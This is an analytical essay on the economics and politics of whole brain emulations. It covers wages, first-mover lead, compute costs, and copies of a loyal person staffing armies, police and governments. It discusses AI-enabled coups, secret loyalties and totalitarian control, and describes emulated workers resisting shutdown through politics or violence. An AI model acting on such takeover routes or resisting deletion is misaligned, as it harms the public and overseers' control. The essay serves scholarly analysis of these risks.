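| $25 | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| $10 | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $6 | $200 million | $100 million |
| $5 | nothing | nothing |

Clients would buy more programming as it got cheaper, so the companies would run more copies than the table assumes. The extra copies would make up for some of the lost profit as the price fell, but at $5 an hour the companies would make no profit however many copies they ran.

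The two companies could agree not to undercut each other, which is fairly easy for two companies but hard for twenty. The price would also stay well above $5 if computers ran short and neither company could rent enough of them to take the other's clients. But the computers' owners would see how much the companies earned from each hour of use and raise the rent. Part of the profit would then go to the owners instead of the companies, until chip makers had built enough computers to bring the rent down.

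If the second company's programmer instead does 10% less work in an hour, work that costs the first company $5 of computer time costs the second $5.56. The first company can then charge $5.55 and keep every client. Its profit is only 55 cents an hour, or $110 million a year on 100,000 copies. If the same programmer had a similar edge over rivals in many trades, and a billion copies were working, the profit would be $1.1 trillion a year. A holder could therefore supply nearly all the workers in a trade at a very thin margin and still become extremely rich.

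### How few originals could be enough

In 1994 Hanson suggested that billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every kind of job. He thought this might happen if either scanning a new person cost far more than copying an existing emulation, or computers were already so cheap that even the earliest emulations ran very fast. Early emulations would then have more experience and lower costs than later ones, and employers would already know what the early ones could do.

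The first condition holds easily at current estimates of what a scan would cost. It is less clear whether that cost would limit the number of competitors. A company that saw a rival making $9 billion in profit would have good reason to spend $4 billion on its own scan. A $100 billion scan would deter far more companies, especially since their entry would lower the price.

Under the second condition, a head start of months becomes a longer head start in experience. At five times human speed, which may be possible on 2026-style chips, an emulation that started work a year before its rival would have five more years of experience, and would keep that lead if both ran at the same speed. Hanson expects typical emulations in a mature economy to run at about a thousand times human speed, so a one-year head start would give a thousand more years of experience. His later work suggests a limit to this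 advantage, because he thinks minds become inflexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries an emulation can't compete with younger ones and has to retire. Its holder could go back to an earlier saved state and train it again, but would lose much of the lead. Newcomers could also enter the market with later scans of young people, who learn better.

By 2016 Hanson's figure had grown, and he expected most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, still about one for every eight million people now alive. He describes them as about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Each clan would go by a single name, such as "John". The leading clans would know one another very well and discriminate against less common ones, so a newly scanned person might struggle to find work even with equal ability.

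The number of people scanned could be quite different from the number of companies or clans that control the scans. If 1,000 companies each held one of the leading clans, competition would push wages towards hardware cost, but a single company that held all 1,000 could set the price for nearly all emulated work. Clans that controlled their own files could also restrict supply. Hanson wrote in 1994 that a copy family might decide centrally how many copies to make, to recover the cost of its training. In his 2016 account, clans also borrow, negotiate over labour and take part in politics as units, and coalitions of them may dominate the politics of firms and cities.

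### Who gains when the margin is gone

Once wages equal hardware cost, holders earn nothing on an extra copy, and the copies earn only enough to keep running. Clients gain because the work is cheap, hardware owners collect the rent, and lenders collect interest on whatever they advanced. Hanson expects the share of world income paid as wages to rise, but an emulation on a subsistence wage would pay most of that wage to whoever owns its computer.

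Carl Shulman argues in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* (2008) that even a very productive emulation in such an economy might receive little of the wealth it produces, because investors would have several candidates when choosing whom to scan, train and rent machines to. An emulation could invest any savings, but would earn no better return than anyone else.

Most people's wealth today is mostly their ability to work, and that wealth would shrink. Hanson thinks total wealth would still grow, and that most people could end up richer if they owned a fair share of it. His example is a person with shares in firms that lend to emulations, whose investment income more than replaces the lost wage. For this to work, emulations would have to compete hard enough for a large part of their wages to go to loan repayments, and the law would have to let lenders enforce the loans. People would also need to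 have spread their savings across different investments beforehand. Hanson recognized that many wouldn't, and he preferred taxing copies to banning them.

A small group of holders could make other people worse off even if all their trades were voluntary. When a client replaces a human programmer at $50 an hour with an emulated one at $10, the client and the holder gain, but the human programmer loses the work. A commenter on one review of Hanson's book argued that the holders couldn't harm outsiders, because outsiders would be unaffected if the holders didn't trade with them, and would trade only if they gained by it. The commenter overlooked people who are not party to the trade.

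Shulman also doubted that emulations would accept being switched off when cheaper workers replaced them. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice in one of Google's server farms. A new programming language comes into use, and emulations of Bob, trained in it, do the same work more cheaply. The Alices know that their landlord is about to switch them off, and that most other emulations expect to be switched off eventually. They might use politics or violence to stay running, and there are enough of them to do so. Investors could keep their property only if whole clans would accept deletion, or if someone could force them to.

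Hanson gave a partial answer in his 1994 essay. He expected selection to favour emulations who see the loss of one copy as something like forgetting a party they had been drunk at, because the clan would lose only what had happened since the last copying. That attitude would suit a copy made for an afternoon's work, but it is harder to apply to the Alices, who expect their whole clan to lose its place. Shulman added that a population obedient enough to accept deletion would also be obedient enough to help its controller create a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a single power at the top level of the world with no effective rival.

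### Would the first project keep its lead?

These wages and profits look different if one project can stay ahead of everyone else. Hanson, Shulman and the economist James Miller disagreed about that in three posts dated 22 November 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, joined in the comments. The posts call emulations "bots".

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson argued that exclusive rights to an emulation that cost less to run than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, so once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within ten years. Eventually one would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative, and news of it would attract enormous investment. Hanson couldn't think of many different ways to build an emulation, so he doubted that the winner would be much more than a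 year ahead.

The winner would then try to make its emulation cheaper by simplifying the model while checking that the emulated person stayed sane. Hanson expected efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude to come easily and later ones to be hard. Winning regulatory approval and acceptance from clients might take months or years, so the first team to succeed might not be the first to sell emulations or to make them really cheap. Its shareholders could still make many trillions. Although Hanson was arguing against a takeover, he allowed that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

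Shulman replied in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that when running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one, the project should put copies of its own engineers to work on improving emulation. A team of thousands of people of mixed ability could become many millions of copies of its best members, limited only by the supply of computers.

He set this out as a small model. Let *s* be the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years already spent on improving emulation. Let *h* be the project's hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The number of researchers at work is then *h* × *e*, and since each adds a researcher-year of knowledge every year:

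ds/dt = h × e(s)

Efficiency, e(s), depends on what the researchers have already learned. If it rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge doubles at a steady rate, and ten times the hardware would cut the time for each doubling from, say, a year to about five weeks. If efficiency rises more slowly than knowledge, each doubling takes longer than the one before, while if it rises faster, each takes less time and the growth rate keeps rising.

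Shulman thought a large increase in hardware would set off an explosion of improvement. In his model, more hardware speeds up progress in every case, but it can't turn slowing progress into runaway progress, because that depends on how quickly good ideas run out. A short burst might be enough for the leader, though. Hanson expected large gains to come easily at first. A thousandfold gain would soon cut the cost of a copy from $5 an hour to half a cent. A project that found those gains while it was still alone would have a huge advantage over a rival a year behind.

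A state could supply the computers by giving the project a large part of the country's server farms. Shulman thought it absurd to expect a government that understood the technology to leave it in private hands, but he described how a company might get the computers. Its emulations could write music, games and books for sale online, through an existing firm that never revealed who had made them. The project could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and company heads who had computers to spare.

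Hanson answered that Shulman had confused wealth with an advantage in getting more of it. Any company that rents out emulated engineers gives up rent when it uses one itself. If the going rate is $50 an hour, an hour of research costs the leader $50 in lost rent, the same amount a rival would pay. Yudkowsky replied that the leader would get its researchers at wholesale prices while others paid retail.

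In the invented example, Hanson's point holds as long as the company could rent out another copy at $50, but not once extra copies would push the price down. A sole holder that limits rentals to protect its price can put additional copies to work on research for the $5 of computer time without losing any rent. So can one that refuses to rent out emulations for fear of leaks. The holder's rivals would then pay $50 or have no emulated researchers at all, so Yudkowsky is right about the early period, when there is one holder. With several competing holders, the market price falls towards hardware cost, and the gap between what a holder and its rivals pay disappears.

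Miller offered a different defence of Hanson. He argued that investors would lend a trailing company whatever it needed if they expected it to profit in the long run, so the leader's extra income wouldn't buy a lasting advantage. Shulman replied that lenders would have to believe that contracts could still be enforced, because a company that won by secretly improving its emulations could become too powerful for its creditors to collect from.

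In *Billion Dollar Bots*, Miller imagined the first emulation as an expensive stunt. A group with $300 million might rent $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand off-peak hours, for the prestige of being first. The emulation might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one, so it would get about a hundred hours of experience. It would not affect wages, but everyone would then expect computing to get cheaper and emulations to transform the economy within their lifetimes. Governments might spend trillions on their own projects years before emulations were cheap. Miller feared that the American and Chinese militaries would each take large risks to get ahead, even if both would have preferred to go slowly. Hanson said there need not be a race to win.

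| | Hanson | Shulman | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over the nearest rival | Probably not much more than a year | May be short, because fast copies could achieve a lot in it | No fixed lead; years pass between the first emulation and cheap ones |
| Secrecy | Progress leaks, and news of success attracts investment | Projects can keep technical secrets for at least a few months | The first team wants publicity |
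| Cost | Dozens of groups try once a 1% chance costs under $1 billion | A project might cost about $1 billion; computers are the limit afterwards | $300 million of rented computing |

None of them priced the scan separately. If scanning one brain costs between $4 billion and $100 billion, Hanson's dozens of groups would probably shrink to a handful of governments and very large companies. A scan that takes many months would also lengthen the winner's lead, because a rival that learned how the winner's software worked would still have to scan a brain to run on it. The rival could avoid the wait if it had already scanned someone or stole the winner's file. Hanson's estimate of a year therefore looks too low for a rival that starts from nothing and too high for one that steals the file.

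The dispute over secrecy is mostly about the people involved. Shulman noted that the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, while counterintelligence against the Nazis worked better. A team chosen for scanning because its members share beliefs might be unusually good at keeping secrets and at keeping prices high together. Hanson replied that a company seeking profit would pick originals for sanity and high earnings, and he saw no reason to expect such people to be fanatically loyal. He pointed out that twins fight and ideological groups split. Shulman answered that a company would make much higher profits if its emulations acted as a cartel, so it might well scan the owner's close friends and family.

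### Would employers copy the most docile people?

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University like Hanson, reviewed *The Age of Em* on the economics website Econlib in 2016. Hanson often bases his predictions about emulations on how people in general behave, but he also says employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who never complained. If they did, he argued, most of Hanson's picture of emulated society, with its romances, religions and clan politics, would be wrong.

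Hanson's post *Caplan Debate Status* quotes Caplan's reasoning that most people wouldn't see emulations as human and neither would the law. Humans would control which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. In Bet On It, Caplan adds that an employer's only selfish reason not to enslave workers is ignorance of what they can do, particularly when the employer can select them for docility. Copying would remove that ignorance. An employer could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death if they failed, measure how much work they did, and hold every later copy to the same standard under threat of pain. Caplan wrote in a July 2016 Econlib post that docile slaves would be even better for the owner, because nobody would have to spend resources on frightening them.

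Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that how docile emulations are matters little for most of his book. He also read up on the economics of slavery and still saw no reason to think that all emulations would be slaves, much less that they would lack human personalities. In a comment on Caplan's review, he wrote that emulations cost money whether or not anyone pays them, and that control isn't always easy, as shareholders in public companies know. In his book, he also says that low wages remove most of the profit from owning a slave. If an hour of work sells for $6 and the computer time costs $5, an owner gains at most $1 an hour by enslaving the worker.

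That last answer works well for the end of the process but poorly for the beginning. The sole holder in the invented example makes $45 an hour from each unpaid copy. A free copy could bargain for a large part of that, so the holder would have a strong motive to prevent it from doing so. The choice of originals and the legal status of emulations would probably both be settled early, while the margin was large.

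The two economists also disagree about pain as a motivator. Hanson argued that it must work poorly in advanced jobs, since employers almost never use it. Caplan replied that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed and still built the bomb. The Soviet example is fair evidence that fear can work on highly skilled people, but it doesn't show that fear would work better than selecting people who enjoy the job.

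Docility makes little difference to the fall in wages, because obedient copies would compete for work at least as hard as any others. Docility matters more for who holds power. Caplan found it reassuring that docile emulations would leave biological humans in charge of politics and business. He thought emulations with ordinary human personalities would be much worse. If they lived through many generations in a single year, he calculated, even a 0.5% chance per generation that they would seize human property would add up to about 40% a year, which implies roughly a hundred generations a year.

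But the humans in charge of docile emulations would mainly be the few who held the files. The Alices might resist eviction, and copies that could refuse to work would give a holder some reason to treat them well. Caplan's workers would neither resist nor refuse, which removes the danger of a revolt but also makes them more useful to whoever owns them.

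## Whether computing costs and rival AI would erase the lead

Hanson's argument about falling wages and the hypothetical example of a company earning $45 an hour from each copy both depend on emulations being cheap to run. The most detailed public estimate for 2026 hardware is about $40,000 an hour to run one emulation, 8,000 times the $5 in that example. At that price, a company that hired out copies of a good programmer would lose nearly all the money it spent.

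The estimate comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo that djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong. Its figures are rough. djbinder says that the ideas are their own and the main text was heavily edited, but that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed arithmetic.

### From synapses to chips

The calculation starts from a moderately detailed brain model by Zanichelli and colleagues. It divides each neuron into five electrical compartments, and its synapses strengthen or tire briefly with use. The computer moves the whole brain forward in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. At each step it does about eight arithmetic operations for every synapse:

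170 trillion synapses × 10,000 steps a second × 8 operations ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

The neurons add only about 2% to this. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual standard for comparing AI hardware, can do 67 trillion operations of this kind a second. It also has much faster circuits for multiplying dense tables of numbers, but the brain's connections are too sparse and irregular to use them. The arithmetic alone would therefore take about 209,000 chips.

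Moving the data is harder still. If each synapse takes 16 bytes and the computer reads all of them 10,000 times a second, it must read about 27 million terabytes a second. One chip can read about three terabytes a second, so emulation would take nine million chips, or 900,000 if engineers could cut the traffic tenfold by arranging the data well.

Nearly all of that computation would be wasted. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so at least 99.9% of the updates would occur when no signal had arrived. A better program would update each synapse only when a signal arrived, using about a hundred operations to calculate how it had changed since the last one. At one signal a second, this would cut the arithmetic for each synapse 800-fold.

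The saving for the whole brain is smaller because the neurons still need an update at every step, and signals have to travel between thousands of chips and reach scattered places in memory. The memo's estimate is a 10- to 50-fold saving overall. Long-term learning roughly doubles the arithmetic, but using less precise numbers halves it. About 5,000 chips could then do the calculations.

Those 5,000 chips could not hold the brain's data, however. A silent synapse takes up as much memory as a busy one, and the extra records required for learning bring the total to three to five petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing everything would take roughly 40,000 to 60,000 of them. The memo gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with 20,000 as the central figure. At $2 an hour per chip, the memo's range would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to rent.

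The lower figures depend on pruning, or deleting the weakest synapses. The memo's main text treats pruning as a possible further saving, but the appendix has already used it to cut the number of chips from 40,000 to 20,000. Nobody has tested pruning on a detailed model of a brain, and an emulation missing a large share of the original brain's connections might be a poor copy of the person. Without pruning, the cost is about $80,000 an hour.

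Zanichelli and colleagues broadly support this calculation. They also find that memory and the links between chips limit models of mammal brains more than arithmetic does, and that updating synapses only when signals arrive saves a great deal of computation. But they call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. Estimates in the 2008 roadmap ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. Their own model leaves out hormone-like signals and the brain's non-neuronal cells, and it uses five compartments per neuron when a realistic neuron might need hundreds. The true cost could therefore be much higher or much lower than $40,000 an hour.

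Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China the closest thing so far to a true model of the human brain. The simulation ran 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. The neurons averaged at most about 1,000 incoming synapses each, compared with about 2,000 in a real brain. Even so, it ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so simulating one hour of brain activity took about three to five days.

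### Why the speed limit is about five

An emulation running at human speed has 100 microseconds to complete each step. At five times human speed it has 20. If 20,000 chips share the work, each simulates 4.3 million neurons, and the arithmetic takes about 11 microseconds. That leaves about nine for exchanging signals with the other chips. At ten times human speed the whole step has to finish in ten microseconds, which is less than the arithmetic alone takes.

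Adding chips would speed up the arithmetic, but it would cost more and would not reduce the network delay. Beyond a hundred times human speed, each step has to finish in under a microsecond, about the time a message takes to cross the network and return. Hanson's typical emulation, which runs a thousand times faster than a person, would need a quite different kind of machine. On a smaller machine with 10,000 chips, the neuron arithmetic takes about 23 microseconds a step, so the memo's cheapest emulation could not quite reach five times human speed.

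### How many emulations the world could run

djbinder calculated how many emulations the world's AI chips could support if each one needed 20,000 chips. Chip counts are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same performance.

| End of year | World stock of AI chips | Emulations on all of them | Emulations on 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 9 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 20 |
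| 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 50 |

The stock figures hold up fairly well. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, put the total at more than 15 million in January 2026 (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*) and estimated 20.2 million at the end of March (*Largest AI Data Center*). It also found that the stock tripled during 2025 (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). If the stock kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 46 million by the end of 2026 and 138 million a year later, so the memo's forecasts may be slightly low.

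These counts are far smaller than the numbers in the economic arguments. The hypothetical company's 100,000 programmers would need two billion chips, about a hundred times the stock in March 2026. Shulman imagined a project running many millions of copies of its best engineers, but the March 2026 stock could have run only about a thousand, even with every AI service in the world shut down.

### The break-even price

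To compete with a human programmer at $50 an hour, an emulation that costs $40,000 an hour has to become 800 times cheaper. If it runs at five times human speed, each hour of work it experiences costs $8,000, so it has to become 160 times cheaper. A few chief executives and fund managers do earn around $40,000 an hour, or $80 million over a working year of 2,000 hours, but copies of such people could hardly fill a labour market.

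The best-known low estimate comes from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on how much computing would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can do. His central figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second, which fifteen H100s can supply for $30 an hour. But Carlsmith was estimating what AI in general would need to match a brain's abilities, not what it would take to reproduce a particular person. He also focused on arithmetic and largely left out memory.

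His figure would be very hard for an emulation to reach because of the memory it needs. Fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes of memory in total, or about one-eighteenth of a bit per synapse, which is too little to record even whether each synapse is strong or weak. Storing one bit per synapse would take about 266 chips and cost $530 an hour.

| Assumption | Chips | Cost per hour | Fall needed to reach $50 |
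|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory, no pruning | 40,000 | $80,000 | 1,600-fold |
| Central estimate, some pruning | 20,000 | $40,000 | 800-fold |
| Heavy pruning | 10,000 | $20,000 | 400-fold |
| One bit per synapse, counting memory only | 266 | $530 | 11-fold |
| Carlsmith's arithmetic, ignoring memory | 15 | $30 | None |

Better hardware could also bring the price down. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer from 2004, with the American El Capitan, which was running by 2024. Processing power rose about 42,400-fold between the two, but memory only 540-fold. At those rates, an 800-fold improvement would take about 12 years for processing and 21 for memory. The two machines did not cost the same, so this is only a loose guide to prices. Twenty-one years from 2026 is 2047, and Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s. The $40,000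 figure is therefore a strong objection if emulation arrives in the next few years, but a much weaker one if it arrives on his schedule.

### When any capable mind will do

Human wages are the right comparison only if people are still the main competition. djbinder thinks AI that can do most human work will probably arrive within five to ten years, and that human emulation would take at least about a year longer, even with the AI's help. If so, the first holder of an emulation would be trying to sell labour in a market that AI systems already supplied.

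The AI would be far cheaper to run than an emulation. Each running copy of a leading model takes about 8 to 16 H100s, so the 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model. Renting the chips for one copy costs $16 to $32 an hour. If future models need a hundred chips each, 20,000 chips could still run 200 copies. By the memo's estimate, writing 2,000 words costs a few cents with a model, while an emulation would take several hours at $40,000 each. This comparison ignores quality, as djbinder partly concedes, but the emulation's text would have to be worth over $100,000 more to justify the cost.

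Cheaper chips would not close this gap, because emulations and AI models both run on them. If chips became 800 times cheaper, an emulation would cost $50 an hour and a model of today's size would cost two to four cents. The gap would narrow only if the emulation's software became more efficient, and a faithful copy of a brain leaves limited room for that. Evolution built the brain out of slow chemistry, and much of the brain controls a body that an emulated office worker would not need.

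Engineers might get around the computing cost by training a smaller network to imitate the emulation, a technique called distillation. This could work well for predicting the next few seconds of someone's behaviour. Teaching the smaller network how the person's memories and beliefs develop over a year might require running the full emulation for a year of its own time, which would cost about $350 million at human speed or $70 million at five times human speed. Even then, the smaller network might be only a simulation of the person.

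Emulation research might also help rival AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a project that solved only part of the problem would probably speed up other AI, because extracting useful abilities from a brain is easier than copying one completely. *Whole brain emulation*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, raises a similar concern. By djbinder's estimate, $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, partly because recent AI owes so little to neuroscience. That seems reasonable for a small programme, but a human emulation might cost hundreds of times as much, and we can infer little from the estimate about spending on that scale.

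In most paid work, the client cares about the result, not who produced it. If AI can do that work for less, an emulation file gives its holder very little power. Power would go instead to the companies with the best AI models and the owners of the chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If they still had that share in March 2026, they owned enough chips for about 700 emulations.

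Developers already depend on these owners. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computers from cloud providers. An emulation holder without its own data centre would be in the same position, and the owner could raise the rent or refuse to renew. But five competing owners can't set the price as a single owner could, and long contracts protect a tenant for a while. The argument that hardware owners would hold all the power is therefore strongest when chips are scarce and the holder urgently needs them.

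Heavy computing needs would also make emulations easier to police. The Epoch total of 15 million H100-equivalents draws more than 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An emulation on 20,000 of them would need roughly 13 megawatts, so a thief who copied the file could not easily hide the machine running it. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, so governments know where to find a large part of it.

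### When only one person will do

Unlike any other AI, an emulation is a copy of a particular person. If a client needs that person, a cheaper mind is no substitute, and whoever holds the emulation can charge as much as the client will pay.

In the simplest case, a rich person wants to continue their own life, which even an excellent AI assistant could not provide. Running the emulation all year would cost about $350 million, but it could run for a few hours at a time. Ten hours a year would cost $400,000, and the operator could keep a saved state in ordinary storage between sessions. The operator would have enormous power over the client, who would depend on it to wake up at all, but much less power over anyone else unless the client still controlled a large company or fortune.

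Legal standing is different because governments create it. An AI can draft a contract or run a firm's accounts, but if a court ruled that an emulation was the same person as its original, the emulation could sign as the owner of the company. Its value would then come from the ruling, regardless of computing costs. Even at $40,000 an hour, running the emulation would cost little compared with the billions of dollars its signature could control, so whoever held it would have a strong reason to influence what it wants. Courts or lawmakers could remove the whole advantage by deciding that the original's rights ended at death, and the holder could not regain it through the market.

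Trust is the hardest case to judge. A board might prefer a copy of a colleague it had known for twenty years to an AI from a company it distrusted. djbinder thinks people overrate this advantage. Researchers can examine a language model's internals more thoroughly than a person's mind, and an emulation's judgement might drift. Living people with good AI tools could also provide the familiar human presence for much less money.

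These are good reasons to doubt that an emulation would deserve trust, but clients might still pay for one, because they choose whom to trust partly by familiarity. Someone who suspects every AI developer of hidden aims may see an old friend's copy as the safer choice, even if the evidence is against it. A hundred copies working around the clock would cost about $35 billion a year, so only large governments and the biggest companies could afford many of them.

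### What could restore the lead

A halt on other AI would remove the competition. The memo treats this as the main situation in which emulations could matter, and djbinder gives it about a 1% chance, by multiplying a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle by a 10% chance that the world could agree to a halt. Both numbers are guesses. The halt would also have to last until the first emulation was built.

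Stopping AI would not by itself make emulations cheap. Even if a strict halt left so many chips idle that their owners charged only for electricity, an emulation on 20,000 chips would cost over $1,300 an hour, about 27 times a $50 hourly wage. This assumes electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Anyone enforcing the halt would have to monitor large data centres, and so could decide which emulations ran. Power might move from the chip owners to the inspectors and the governments behind them, and whoever held an emulation would still need permission to run it.

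A much cheaper emulation would matter more. In a 2023 workshop talk, *How much compute is needed to run a human brain emulation*, Michael Andregg suggested that computing might be less of an obstacle than people assume if an emulation only has to reproduce the brain's circuits, without the finer biology. He still saw the connections between parts of the machine as a significant challenge. Chips that work more like neurons could help. Zanichelli and colleagues describe Intel's Hala Point, a research system with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses that computes only when signals arrive. Matching the number of synapses in the brain would take about 1,300 such systems, and their synapses would be simplified.

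If someone did find a way to run a faithful emulation on 15 chips, the chips in use in March 2026 would be enough for about 1.3 million copies, compared with about a thousand at 20,000 chips each. Writers on emulation call such a stock of cheap, existing computing power a hardware overhang. But each copy would cost $30 an hour to run, about as much as present AI systems, so the copies would earn a large margin only where clients preferred them or where a halt had kept better AI off the market.

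## How copies could staff an army, a police force or a government

A government might run emulations even if they cost far more than human staff or ordinary AI, because it might want obedience more than cheap labour. Every ruler depends on other people to carry out orders. A president who wants to cancel an election needs officials to withhold the ballots, police to clear the streets and soldiers to ignore the courts. Any of them may refuse, stall or warn somebody, and the president can't be sure beforehand who will.

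If the president held an emulation of one capable and loyal officer, copies of that officer could fill all of these posts. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how this might happen. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will accept deletion to further the group's aims.

### Finding a loyal mind and keeping it loyal

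The holder would first make copies from one saved state and test them. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the running software. The testers might tell one copy that the president had died, offer another a bribe and order a third to fire on a crowd. Each copy would think the situation was real. The testers could then delete it, and the next copy would start with no memory of the test. They couldn't keep testing a living officer this way, because the officer would remember the first fake emergency and suspect later ones.

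If the saved state passed, the holder could make any number of copies with the same motives. The copies would then change with experience. A guard who spends months watching prisoners, for example, may come to pity them. Shulman's remedy is to delete each copy after a short period of work, before its views drift, and replace it with a fresh one from the same saved state.

Short service would also suit an early, imperfect emulation, because a copy that ran for only a week would stop before errors in its rules for slow learning became noticeable.

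However, a fresh copy knows nothing that happened after its state was saved. Shulman suggests that where a job needs background knowledge, one copy could learn the material and the holder could save its state again and copy from there. The holder would then have to repeat the loyalty tests, because the new experiences might have changed the copy. A detective who has spent a year learning a case, for example, may have changed in that time. The method therefore suits guard duty or watching cameras much better than diplomacy or running a ministry.

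The tests would also miss some things. Inspecting the software might reveal little at first, because Hanson expected people to build emulations while understanding the brain only at its lowest levels. The staged situations would cover only what the testers had thought of. Copies fresh from one saved state would also share the same weak points, so a forged order or a moving speech that would persuade only some human soldiers would probably persuade either all of the copies or none. An enemy who stole the file could run staged tests until it found something that persuaded them.

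A holder can delete a copy without its consent, but a copy that dreads the end of its shift has a reason to cheat or sabotage, which would make it a poor guard. Shulman gives two reasons to think that some people would consent. One is the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is continuity of memory and character. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. As Shulman notes, the question covered only a person's future self. A deleted guard's replacement is more like a twin who never lived through the guard's last week, so the survey is weak evidence about guards.

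His other reason is devotion to a cause. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Holders could look for such people, then strengthen the trait by educating thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keeping the best and deleting the rest.

### One watcher for every resident

Shulman wrote that a superorganism with enough copies could staff an ideologically uniform army, civil service and police force, perhaps with one copy for every other resident of the country. He thought a state could use them to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, to enforce a liberal democratic constitution, or to create what he called "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

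Running costs decide whether any of this is possible. A copy that watched one resident around the clock would work 8,760 hours a year.

| Cost of running a copy for an hour | Yearly cost of watching one resident |
|---|---|
| $40,000 (central estimate for 2026 hardware) | $350 million |
| $5 | $43,800 |
| Half a cent | $44 |

At $5 an hour, a price that would already have transformed the labour market, watching each resident full-time would cost more than the average income in most countries. An hour of checking each day would cost about $1,800 per resident. An ordinary government could afford Shulman's arrangement only if the price fell to around a cent an hour, and by then ordinary AI would probably do the watching for less. Copies would be more useful in jobs where the ruler feared betrayal, such as guarding the leadership, commanding troops and deciding whom to arrest.

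A dictatorship can also manage with far fewer watchers. Caplan (2008) argued in *The totalitarian threat* that the Soviet Union after Stalin showed that a state can keep a whole nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

A computer that draws 13 megawatts can't be carried into the field, so an army of copies would have to steer robots, drones and vehicles from a distance, over a link that an enemy could jam. Hanson described such remote bodies in 1994, and thought they would make economic sense only where communication was cheap enough. On 2026 hardware, all the world's AI chips could not run a force of 2,000 copies. If the price fell to $50 an hour per copy, that force would cost $2.4 million a day, which many governments and some individuals could afford.

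*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar argument about AI workers. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, it argues, and AI systems loyal to one person could replace all three, so strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force. It adds that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those troops could stop other forces from intervening. All of this applies to emulations too, if they become cheap. The report's warning about secret loyalties also applies, since a holder could choose an original who was privately devoted to them, and every copy would share that devotion. It might be harder to detect than an AI system's loyalties, because auditors could examine the AI's training data and code, as the report recommends, but nobody recorded the life that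 formed the person's loyalties. Developers can also write rules that forbid an AI system to help with a coup, whereas the holder of an emulation would have to choose an original who would refuse. Other parts of the argument apply less well, because the report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts and runs in millions of copies. An emulation would be no more able than its original and, on present estimates, enormously more expensive than such AI.

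### The two-power example

Shulman also thought that superorganisms would be harder to deter from war. He imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by superorganisms and the other by individuals who care about their own survival. Whichever attacks first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's inhabitants.

Attacking would give each self-concerned individual a 90% chance of death, a very strong reason to keep the peace. The superorganisms would lose the same share of their members, but they delete and replace copies every day and could replace the dead as they built new computers with the spoils of war. Shulman concluded that the superorganisms would find the loss no worse than ordinary deletion.

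Saved states are easy to protect from retaliation, because each takes up only about two petabytes and the holder can keep duplicates in many places. Computers are much harder to replace, and if the retaliation hit power stations and chip factories, the survivors might have billions of saved states and almost nothing to run them on. If their own strike had destroyed the enemy completely, they couldn't count on capturing its factories either. A threatened country could therefore recover some deterrence by aiming at data centres and chip plants instead of cities.

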